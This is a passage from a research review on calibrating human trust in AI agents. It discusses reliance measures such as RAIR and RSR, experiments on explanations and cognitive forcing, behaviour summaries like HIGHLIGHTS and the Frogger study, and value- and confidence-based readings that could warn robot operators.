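Matching a user's average acceptance rate to the agent's accuracy would not solve this. If an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user could accept 80 of the 100 at random, 64 of them right and 16 wrong. Her acceptance rate would equal the agent's accuracy, but her trust would have no resolution, in Lee and See's terms, because she could not tell when the agent was wrong.

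Final accuracy can also be misleading. If each case has only two possible answers, a user who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one. The user then makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions without explanations and 76 + 2 = 78 with them. The explanations appear to help, but she could have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading it.

Whether the explanations help depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does $k$ units, her mistakes do $16 + 10k$ units of harm without explanations and $4 + 18k$ with them. The explanations increase the total harm whenever $k$ is greater than 1.5. In safety-critical work $k$ may be far greater, and with $k = 10$ the total rises from 116 to 184.

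### Measures that separate right advice from wrong

Comparing acceptance of right and wrong answers is already much better than counting agreement. Schemmer and colleagues object, however, that it doesn't reveal whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A user may accept a wrong answer because it persuaded her or because she had made the same mistake on her own. They therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them answer again. Only cases in which the advice contradicts the first answer count:

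$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{IA}_i}$$

RAIR, or relative AI reliance, is the share of correctable mistakes that people correct. $\mathrm{CA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer in case $i$ was wrong and the advice was right, and $\mathrm{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if the person also switched to the right answer. RSR, or relative self-reliance, is the share of misleading advice that people resist. $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and $\mathrm{CSR}_i$ is 1 if the person also kept the right answer. All four variables are 0 otherwise. A perfect user would score 1 on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because nobody can detect random errors.

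Suppose that the user in the example, working alone, gets right 56 of the 80 cases that the agent gets right and 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong, for a total of 70. Suppose also that she never changes an answer the agent agrees with. The agent can then correct her in 24 cases and mislead her in 14. Without explanations, she switches to the agent's answer in 8 of the 24 and keeps her own in 10 of the 14, so RAIR is 33% and RSR is 71%. With explanations, she switches in 20 of the 24 but keeps her own answer in only 2 of the 14, so RAIR rises to 83% and RSR falls to 14%.

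Schemmer and colleagues used the two measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program that advised them was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the program. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, not a significant difference. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

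They conclude that people did not simply follow the program more often, because RSR did not fall significantly. The evidence for this is thin, since their test statistic implies that the true change in RSR could be anywhere from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five. The highlighting may therefore have reduced people's resistance to bad advice as much as it improved their use of good advice.

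Schemmer and colleagues also propose a standard for reliance that is good enough. They call it appropriate if the person and the AI together perform better than either alone:

$$P_{H\&AI} > \max(P_H, P_{AI})$$

The user in the example fails this test with or without explanations. She makes 74 or 78 correct decisions, which is more than the 70 she gets right alone but fewer than the agent's 80.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibration by the reward it costs. Their trust calibration distance is the difference between the reward that the best possible decisions would have earned and the reward the team did earn:

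$$T = \sum_t \left(r_t^{\text{best}} - r_t^{\text{team}}\right)$$

Here $r_t^{\text{best}}$ is the reward for the best option at step $t$, and $r_t^{\text{team}}$ is the reward for the option the team chose. $T$ suits agents that make long series of decisions because it doesn't require a first answer from the person. But it depends heavily on the reward. With a reward of one point per correct decision, $T$ falls from 26 to 22 in the example, as if calibration had improved. With a penalty of 10 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one, $T$ rises from 116 to 184. $T$ also counts cases in which the person and the agent both chose wrongly, where trusting one instead of the other would have changed nothing.

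RAIR and RSR would need adapting for a robot. A researcher could ask the operator whether she or the robot should drive, show her a competence explanation, and let her choose again. The researcher could then simulate both options many times to find which is more likely to succeed. A single drive would not be a fair test of her choice, because a robot with a 90% chance of success still fails one drive in ten, and such a failure would not by itself mean she was wrong to leave it in control.

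### Experiments with AI advisers

Most experiments on this subject use classifiers, which advise on single cases while a person makes the final decision. They provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning agents that act over time, but they are the best evidence on how people respond to explanations in general.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) began *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by reviewing earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every study, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations can look useful in such a study merely because they make people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

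In a series of experiments, 1,626 people judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The experiments used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In a pilot study, this effect was weaker when participants also saw highlights on the words supporting the opposite verdict.

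*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a better score can hide this problem. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following advice more often in general is enough to raise the score this much.

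Explanations that show similar examples may involve a more obvious trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9% higher with them than with explanations based on features of the case, but RSR was 1.0 to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These ranges are confidence intervals, and their width leaves the size of both effects very uncertain.

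Averaged over many studies, explanations show little benefit. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* describes a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, in which neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected the performance of people working with AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that also found no significant difference between AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations may still influence people, since Bansal and colleagues found that gains when the advice is right and losses when it is wrong can cancel out.

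### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose work Raees and Papangelis review, treat overreliance as partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain. For instance, people are less likely to rely too much on an AI when a wrong answer would embarrass them in front of their boss than when they are only judging the mood of a tweet. Raees and Papangelis also list task difficulty among the factors that made reliance less appropriate.

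A rough calculation shows why a participant might not bother to check. Checking is worthwhile if $p \times L > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the check exposes an error, $L$ is the loss it prevents and $c$ is the value of the time and effort it takes. Someone who earns 12 cents per correct answer and expects to catch an error one time in five gains an average of 2.4 cents per check, which is little reward for a minute's careful reading. If the check could prevent the loss of a £50,000 vehicle, the same one-in-five chance would make it worth £10,000. Experiments with tiny payments may therefore exaggerate how much people would over-rely on an agent when the stakes are high. However, $c$ is also higher for an operator who has to watch several screens at once.

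On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. An operator can verify at a glance that debris lies to the robot's right. But someone shown highlighted words in a hotel review still has to do nearly all the work of judging it, and an operator told that the robot has a 90% chance of success cannot check that on the spot.

### Telling people about limitations

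If explanations persuade too easily, it may help to tell people plainly where a system fails. Ventura and colleagues tested this by giving each participant one of five introductions to the skin-lesion program. Four groups saw either no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, but learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. All participants then judged 15 cases.

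The group that had heard about this weakness trusted the predictions more than the group that saw no examples, with average ratings of 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether this counts as better calibration depends on which measure of the program's performance the ratings are compared with. The two groups differed significantly in three of six such comparisons. Ventura and colleagues call the effect reliable in their summary but inconsistent in their discussion, and the second description fits the numbers better.

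The warning may not have caused the difference, because the group that received it had also seen two examples. That group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, which is a fairer comparison.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising, since participants did not know the correct diagnoses. The set of cases people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched performance, while the introductions added about 3%. The study recorded only ratings, so it does not show whether anyone would have acted differently.

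### Remedies

Raees and Papangelis found the most encouraging results for methods that make people think before they accept advice, such as cognitive forcing and second opinions. Cognitive forcing can mean requiring users to commit to their own answer before they see the system's advice. The review lists example-based explanations, feature-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Most of these findings are based on only one to three studies. Across the review, seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect.

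Cognitive forcing also complicates the measurement of reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies asked people to answer before they saw the advice, because measures such as RAIR and RSR require it. Everyone in those studies, including the control groups, therefore received one of the more promising remedies for overreliance. People who see an agent's proposal straight away may overrely on it more than these experiments suggest. Forming a judgement first also takes time, which a doctor considering treatment advice may have but the supervisor of a moving robot often won't.

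*Adjust for Trust* proposes explaining the AI's advice only when the user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that people will then reject good advice less often and examine explanations more critically. This could work, but low trust is sometimes justified, and a persuasive explanation might then lead the user to dismiss a sound doubt. Bansal and colleagues instead varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. Their system explained only its own answer when confidence was high and also explained the alternative when confidence was low. This did not significantly improve decisions, although agreement with the AI seemed to move in the right direction.

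Software can also advise people when to trust the AI. Henrique and Santos trained an algorithm on the circumstances of each decision and the opinions of the person and the AI, to estimate the best choice and flag any opinion that differed from that choice. On data from three earlier studies, following the algorithm would have earned 10 to 38% more reward than the original participants earned. But no user saw the flags, and a live user would also have to decide whether to trust the algorithm.

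The review's evidence comes mostly from people with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A method that stops online participants from accepting bad advice about unfamiliar tasks may work less well for trained operators, who already have habits and opinions.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it does not fit. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, but this doesn't settle whether she decided well, because she could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone more experienced.

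Benk and Sokol distinguish small worlds, where the possible states and consequences are known, from large worlds, where people cannot list them all and may not be sure of their own goals. Calibrating trust requires a standard of correctness that stays the same while people use the system. A small world provides one, but in a large world an AI may change what users want, leaving no fixed standard for judging their trust. Benk and Sokol also want AI to help people work out their goals and options and decide whether to delegate at all.

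Benk and Sokol expect resistance to judging decisions by their process rather than their outcome, because people find it hard to call a decision good if it ends in a head injury, however sound the reasoning. Another objection is that calibration only needs a better mathematical definition. They reply that such definitions work only in "small worlds", where goals and probabilities are known. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

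Calibration fits the cratered field well because the field is a small world, but the mission around it may not be one. An operator who knows the robot's chance of reaching a wounded soldier still has to consider whether to wait for a helicopter instead, and the measures in this section would not detect her failure to consider it. But once she has chosen the robot, she must decide whether to leave it in control. If she misjudges its competence, it may drive into a crater even if she considered the alternatives carefully.

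## Showing people selected examples of an agent's behaviour

An operator deciding whether to leave a robot in control of a vehicle doesn't have time to watch it complete a thousand drives, and most of each drive is uneventful. A behaviour summary is a short selection of clips or situations meant to convey how an agent behaves overall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences of states and actions. People who watch such a summary still have to work out for themselves how good the agent is and where it will fail.

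### How software picks the clips

Typically, software runs the agent many times in simulation, scores every state the agent passes through, keeps high-scoring states that differ from one another, and plays a clip of a few seconds around each. The scoring method therefore heavily affects which clips viewers see.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by how much depends on the choice of action there. A driver choosing between two streets that lead home equally fast is in an unimportant state. A driver approaching a motorway exit is in an important one, because missing it causes a long delay. The importance of a state is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

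$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar score. They call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$C(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the average value of all the actions available in state $s$, and the state counts as critical if $C(s)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ that the researchers choose. The two scores can differ a good deal, as these invented action values for the robot in the cratered field show:

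| Robot's position | Right | Left | Up | Down | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 90 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Crater above | 90 | 88 | −101 | 88 | 191 | 48.75 |
| Craters above and below | 90 | 88 | −101 | −101 | 191 | 96 |

Open ground scores low on both measures, so neither method would show a clip of it. The HIGHLIGHTS score is the same for one crater as for two, because it depends only on the worst move, which a well-trained robot would never make. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and expect it to matter most when an agent has many possible actions.

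Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs only the policy. A state is critical if the entropy of the policy there, a measure of how random its choice of action is, falls below a threshold:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s) < t$$

This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't affect the outcome, so they trained their agents with a method that rewards randomness as well as success. They still found the version based on action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the simulator to raise its entropy.

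High-scoring states are often nearly identical, so a summary chosen by score alone can be repetitive. The basic version of HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, replacing the lowest-scoring clip whenever a new state scored higher. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state scores higher, so a lower-scoring but different situation can stay in the summary. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group.

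### Telling a good agent from a worse one

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched clips of two agents, without seeing their scores, and chose which one should play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

In an experiment with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. It was clearer in another experiment with 48 people, where the odds were three times as high with basic HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

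HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants often explained their choice by noting that a ghost had caught the weaker agent in one of its clips. A summary that happened to include a failure was more useful than one without one.

Watching an agent's first few minutes of play is also a way of selecting examples, and clips from the start were particularly misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on, since participants often called it risky.

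People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. HIGHLIGHTS clearly improved their choices over random clips for one pair of agents, but it did not make them more confident in those choices. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Choosing the better of two agents is also easier than deciding whether either is good enough. An operator who ranks every pair of robots correctly could still send the best one on a mission it will fail.

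Huang and colleagues came closer to this decision by asking people when they would take control. They began with Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, and gave 72 people either a set of critical states or the statement that the policy wins 95% of its games. They made up the sets themselves so that each contained at most one kind of error. When a clip showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people trusted the policy much less (p < 0.0001). When a set left out an important situation, people's trust ratings did not fall, although they seemed slightly more inclined to take control. People who had seen only correct behaviour tended to take control less often than those who had read the win rate, but almost half of them would still have intervened in a critical situation.

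The main study used two policies trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. Their crash rates were close, at about one every 700 steps for the better policy and one every 640 for the worse, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled. The 60 participants watched both policies in ten critical states, in randomly chosen states or in a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in various traffic situations.

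Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups made no such distinction. Reported trust was also higher for the better policy, but not significantly. Conlon and colleagues found a similar gap between people's behaviour and their questionnaire answers with their robots.

Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take over in general, even from the worse policy. Huang and colleagues regard this as building trust, but it is a benefit only where the policy can handle the situation. They measured it over seven critical situations, and the worse policy fails in at least two of them. The clips therefore helped people tell the policies apart but also made them more willing to leave a flawed one in control. Nobody in the study took over a moving car, so it is unknown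 how they would have acted.

### Eleven summaries of three Frogger agents

A viewer may also need to know exactly what an agent is bad at. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then across a river on logs to reach lilypads. They trained three agents and deliberately gave two of them a defect.

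The "optimized" agent had settings tuned for good play. The "high-vision" agent detected cars from much further away, which made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves. The "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, where the others received 200. As reaching a lilypad earned only 5,000, it learned to stay out of the river and never reached one. Despite its name, its defect was a badly chosen reward. Over 2,000 test games with three lives each, the agents performed as follows:

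| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |

Sequeira and Gervasio picked clips by several criteria, which they call interestingness elements. Frequency is how often the agent visited a state. Execution certainty is how consistently it acted there, which they measure by the evenness of its actions:

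$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a p(a|s)\ln p(a|s)$$

Here $p(a|s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$, and $N$ is the number of actions. The evenness is 0 if the agent always took the same action in that state and 1 if it took all $N$ actions equally often.

Two more criteria use the value function. A maximum is a state valued at least as highly as every state the agent has seen follow it, such as sitting on a log in front of a lilypad. A minimum is the reverse, such as being back at the bottom of the screen after dying. The last criterion picks the most likely sequence of moves from a minimum to a maximum. Counting visits was practical because each agent encountered fewer than 400 distinct situations, but agents with deep networks need other measures, which later work supplies.

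These criteria produced 11 kinds of summary. Six had four clips of a single type, and three combined two clips from each end of a scale, such as the most and least frequent states. Another had one clip of each of the six types, and the last showed a single longer sequence. The other clips each lasted about five seconds.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77, after excluding those who did badly on a quiz about the rules or rushed through the survey. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with all three agents side by side. They judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

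Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether people understood how the three agents compared by measuring the divergence between people's average ratings of the agents and the agents' results. The divergence is 0 if the relative ratings match the relative results and 1 if they differ as much as possible.

| Clips shown | Error about reaching advanced levels | Error about needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
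| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain actions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain actions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain actions | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent states | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw summaries of frequent states judged almost perfectly which agents could reach advanced levels, but were the worst at judging which ones needed help. Summaries of infrequent states had nearly the opposite effect. Summaries that combined both ends of a scale avoided large errors on both questions, with no more clips than the one-sided summaries.

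One-sided summaries also misled people about individual agents. On a separate error scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of how far the high-vision agent could get were off by 0.95 after clips of maxima and by 0.48 after clips of minima. But clips of minima appear to have made people underrate the optimized agent, and could leave the impression that all three agents failed equally. Summaries of infrequent states led people to judge correctly where the optimized agent needed practice (an error of 0.00) but badly misled them about the high-vision agent (0.75). No kind of summary led people to judge every agent correctly on every question.

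The summary with one clip of each type produced large errors and the lowest confidence, even though it had six clips and most others had four. Sequeira and Gervasio believe that the mixture confused people, and that they underrated the agents because half the clips showed unfavourable, rare or uncertain moments. The single sequence produced the highest confidence and conveyed fairly well how the agents compared. It may be a good choice when a viewer has time for only one clip.

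The results for the fear-water agent are harder to interpret. The measure for individual agents compares the spread of people's ratings with the spread of the agent's results, and this agent's results had no spread, because it finished every test game on level 1 with all three lives lost. People's ratings always vary a little, so the error would have been close to 1 even if their average rating had been exactly right. The errors of 0.98 or 0.99 for overall aptitude after every summary therefore don't show that people badly misjudged this agent. When Sequeira and Gervasio compared the three agents with one another, they listed the fear-water agent as seriously misjudged only after clips of minima or of frequent states.

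People's views on where this agent needed practice were also wrong by at least 0.44 with every summary. Sequeira and Gervasio based the correct answer on the number of deaths in each part of the game, and an agent that never enters the river cannot die there. They say that its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs, yet their measure counted anyone who said it needed practice on the river as wrong. The study therefore gives good evidence that one-sided clips mislead, but weaker evidence that no summary could have revealed this defect.

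The study also did not measure trust or reliance, so it provides no direct evidence about whether anyone would have handed control of the game to one of these agents. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would think they were watching people. Participants may therefore have judged the agents by what they expect of a human, who would be unlikely to stand on a river bank until a car came.

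### Judging whether an update helped

Agents change after deployment, often because users correct them, and a new version can be worse than the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people notice when this happens. They analysed data from 280 participants who coached an agent on a small board. The agent earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step.

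In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. Software then searched a set of pre-trained policies for the one that best matched their corrections so far. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. One group was only notified that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The two versions played on the board participants had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the versions' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call the salient contrast.

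The correct choice was the version with the higher average score over 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the contrast board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the same board again did so 42.0% of the time (p = 0.0002 for the difference), which is below the 50% expected from guessing. When the update had helped, the contrast board had only a small advantage.

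The replay misled people although it was accurate. Participants who saw it judged most accurately whether the agent had improved on that board. But the software had picked the new version because it agreed with corrections made on boards like this one, so the replay showed the update where it was most likely to look good. In the group without a choice, 74% of updates improved play on the corrected board, but only 65% improved average play across all 18 boards.

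Solomon and colleagues then let participants choose between playing one more round themselves and having the final agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. The contrast group delegated most often, but the difference was significant only compared with the random board (p = 0.02), not with the same board (p = 0.068) or the notice alone (p = 0.078). These were one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to 0.04, 0.14 and 0.16.

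More delegation is not necessarily better. More encouragingly, people in the contrast group who delegated had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006), a difference that did not appear in the other groups. The contrast group's reliance seems to have followed the agent's competence to some extent, which is closer to calibration than a higher delegation rate would be.

Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect any of this, averaging 4.98 for the same board and 4.90 for the contrast board, not a significant difference. Participants rated the same board significantly higher on one item, whether the demonstration helped people see how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who relied on user ratings might well have chosen the demonstration that hid harmful updates.

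To find the contrast board, the software must score both versions on many boards, using a rule that reflects what the user wants. A developer who can do that could simply tell the user which version has the higher average score. None of the groups received average scores, so the study does not show that clips work better than a number.

A contrast board can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a new version scores one point more than the old one on 17 boards and ten points less on the eighteenth. The new version is better by about 0.4 points per board on average, but the contrast board shows only its failure on the eighteenth. In a game, this would lead the user to reject an improvement. But if the failure meant driving into a crater, she might be right to reject the update regardless of the average.

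### Whoever picks the clips shapes the trust

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its missions. Its manufacturer could show a customer five clips of successful missions, and a competitor could show her five failures. All ten clips would be genuine. If she initially considered every success rate equally likely and mistook each set for a random sample, she would estimate a success rate of 86% from the manufacturer's clips alone and 14% from the competitor's alone. Choosing clips at random would not prevent this if the manufacturer could repeat the draw in private. Five random clips all show successes about 8% of the time, so the manufacturer would need about 13 draws on average to get such a set.

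Amir and Amir note that real scouting videos often show only a player's successes, and they intend their summaries to include interesting states whether or not the agent does well in them. But a selection can mislead unintentionally. In the Frogger study, the agents stayed the same and only the choice of clips changed, yet the kind of summary accounted for about 32% of the variation in people's ratings of how far the optimized agent could get, and 39% for the high-vision agent. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) also cites experiments in which people's interpretation of a policy depended heavily on the examples they saw.

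HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own value function to decide which states are important, which is a problem if the agent is badly trained. A robot that has not learned that debris can throw it into a crater will assign similar values to driving onto the debris and going around it. The square in front of the debris then gets a low importance score and may never appear in the summary, although that is where the operator most needs to see the robot drive. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may overlook states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

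Huang and colleagues hope that viewers will notice when an important situation is missing. To do so, viewers must know the task well and infer from ten examples what else the policy treats as critical, which Huang and colleagues call a significant burden. In their Pong study, a missing situation did not lower people's trust ratings.

Rare failures may be missing from the recorded games from which examples are selected. If an agent fails once in 500 games, a program that simulates 50 games has only about a 10% chance of recording a failure. Software can also search for failures, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* mentions a method that presents a state in which a neural network violates a stated requirement. Such a search produces the opposite bias, because a viewer who sees only failures cannot tell how often they happen.

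A clip shows what happened but not how often it happens, so it needs to be shown with a frequency. Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how likely each situation is, so that people don't give a single event too much or too little weight. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on overall performance and a short note on what each clip is meant to show. In the cratered field, a clip of the robot sliding into a crater might carry the caption "debris beside a crater: 12 failures in 40 drives". The operator could then recognise the danger from the clip and see from the figures how often the robot fails there. None of the studies described here tested clips combined with figures in this way.

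Written summaries avoid some of these problems by drawing on more behaviour than anyone could watch. Admoni and colleagues logged 50 games per agent as text and had a language model describe the agent's habits and weaknesses. According to one description, an agent generally avoided moving obstacles but behaved inconsistently when the obstacles were close together. People preferred these descriptions to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents from the descriptions at least as well as from the clips. Six experts also wrote their own summaries, which largely matched the model's.

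But language models can invent plausible patterns, and a reader who has only the summary cannot check it against what the agent did. The method still involves selection, because the model writes ten summaries of each agent and the software picks one that is neither too general nor too specific. Fifty games are also too few to reveal most rare failures, however well the model describes the games.

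## Reporting the agent's internal signs of confidence and unfamiliarity

Clips must be recorded before a mission, so an operator cannot rely on them for warnings about the field the robot is crossing now. A trained network produces new numbers at every step, such as the probability of each action and the estimated value of the state. Software can show these numbers to the operator while the robot drives, but this helps only if they correlate with the agent's actual competence.

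Sequeira and colleagues designed a set of such readings for deep reinforcement learning. They adopted the idea of interestingness from the Frogger study but replaced its counts of visited states with measures that work for neural networks. Each reading lies between −1 and 1. It uses only data from the run so far, so software can calculate it while the agent is running. They call this self-assessment, although separate software calculates the readings and the agent doesn't use them.

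### Readings from the value function

The value reading places the current state between the lowest and highest estimates recorded in testing:

$$\mathcal{V}(t) = 2V_{[0,1]}(s_t) - 1$$

Here $V_{[0,1]}$ is the value function rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all test runs is 0 and the highest is 1. If the robot's estimates range from 0 to 100, a square with an estimate of 87 gets a reading of 0.74. High readings should mean the agent is near its goal. But the scale depends on the agent's own estimates, so even an agent that nearly always fails gets a reading of 1 in the state with its highest estimate.

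Goal conduciveness measures how fast the value is rising or falling:

$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \frac{\rho\, m_t}{\sqrt{1 + (\rho\, m_t)^2}}$$

Here $m_t$ is the change in $V_{[0,1]}$ per step, estimated from the last few steps. Dividing by the square root keeps the result between −1 and 1. Sequeira and colleagues set the scaling factor $\rho$ to 100, so a rise of 0.01 per step gives 0.71 and a fall of 0.05 gives −0.98. A sudden fall may mean that something has gone wrong, but all large falls give results close to −1, so the result barely shows how severe the fall is.

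Incongruity compares what happened with what the value function had predicted:

$$\mathcal{I}(t) = r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_{t-1})$$

The software then divides the result by the range of rewards in the task. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and the robot moves from a square valued at 87 to one valued at 88, with a reward of −1. The result is −1 + 88 − 87 = 0, so nothing surprising happened. If debris knocks the robot onto a square valued at 60 instead, the result is −28, or −0.14 after division by the reward range of 200. Incongruity can therefore alert an operator to a surprise only after it has happened.

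All three readings depend on the value function, which is least reliable in unfamiliar states. Training corrects the function's estimates by comparing them with the rewards that follow, which is possible only for states the agent visits. In other states, the network still produces an estimate, based on whatever similarities to visited states it has learned to detect. Witty and colleagues found that these estimates were always too high in the altered Amidar games.

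Part of the reason is probably that the game Amidar has no negative rewards, so when an agent stands still and earns almost nothing, its estimate can hardly be too low. Another likely cause is that the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If four moves are each worth 50 and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the highest of the four averages 58.75. Witty and colleagues used a training method designed to reduce this bias, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

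Incongruity may not expose the error, because wrong estimates can still agree from one step to the next. For example, if an Amidar agent stands still, earns nothing and has an estimate of 10 at every step, its incongruity with $\gamma$ at 0.99 is 0 + 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. This looks almost normal, although the estimate is wrong by 10.

### Why a confident policy can be wrong

Confidence, as Sequeira and colleagues define it, measures how strongly the policy favours some actions over others. With $n$ actions available,

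$$\mathcal{C}(t) = 1 - 2J(\pi(\cdot|s_t)), \qquad J = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{a}\pi(a|s_t)\log\pi(a|s_t)$$

$J$ is the evenness measure from the Frogger study, applied here to the policy's probabilities instead of counts of past actions. It again runs from 0, when the policy always chooses the same action, to 1, when all actions are equally likely.

If the robot's policy gives its four moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.94 in natural logarithms. Dividing it by log 4, or 1.39, gives a $J$ of about 0.68 and a confidence of −0.36. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, $J$ falls to about 0.12 and confidence rises to 0.76. When the other three moves are equally likely, confidence reaches 0 only once the policy gives one move a probability of about 0.81. An operator would therefore be mistaken to read −0.36 as "probably wrong".

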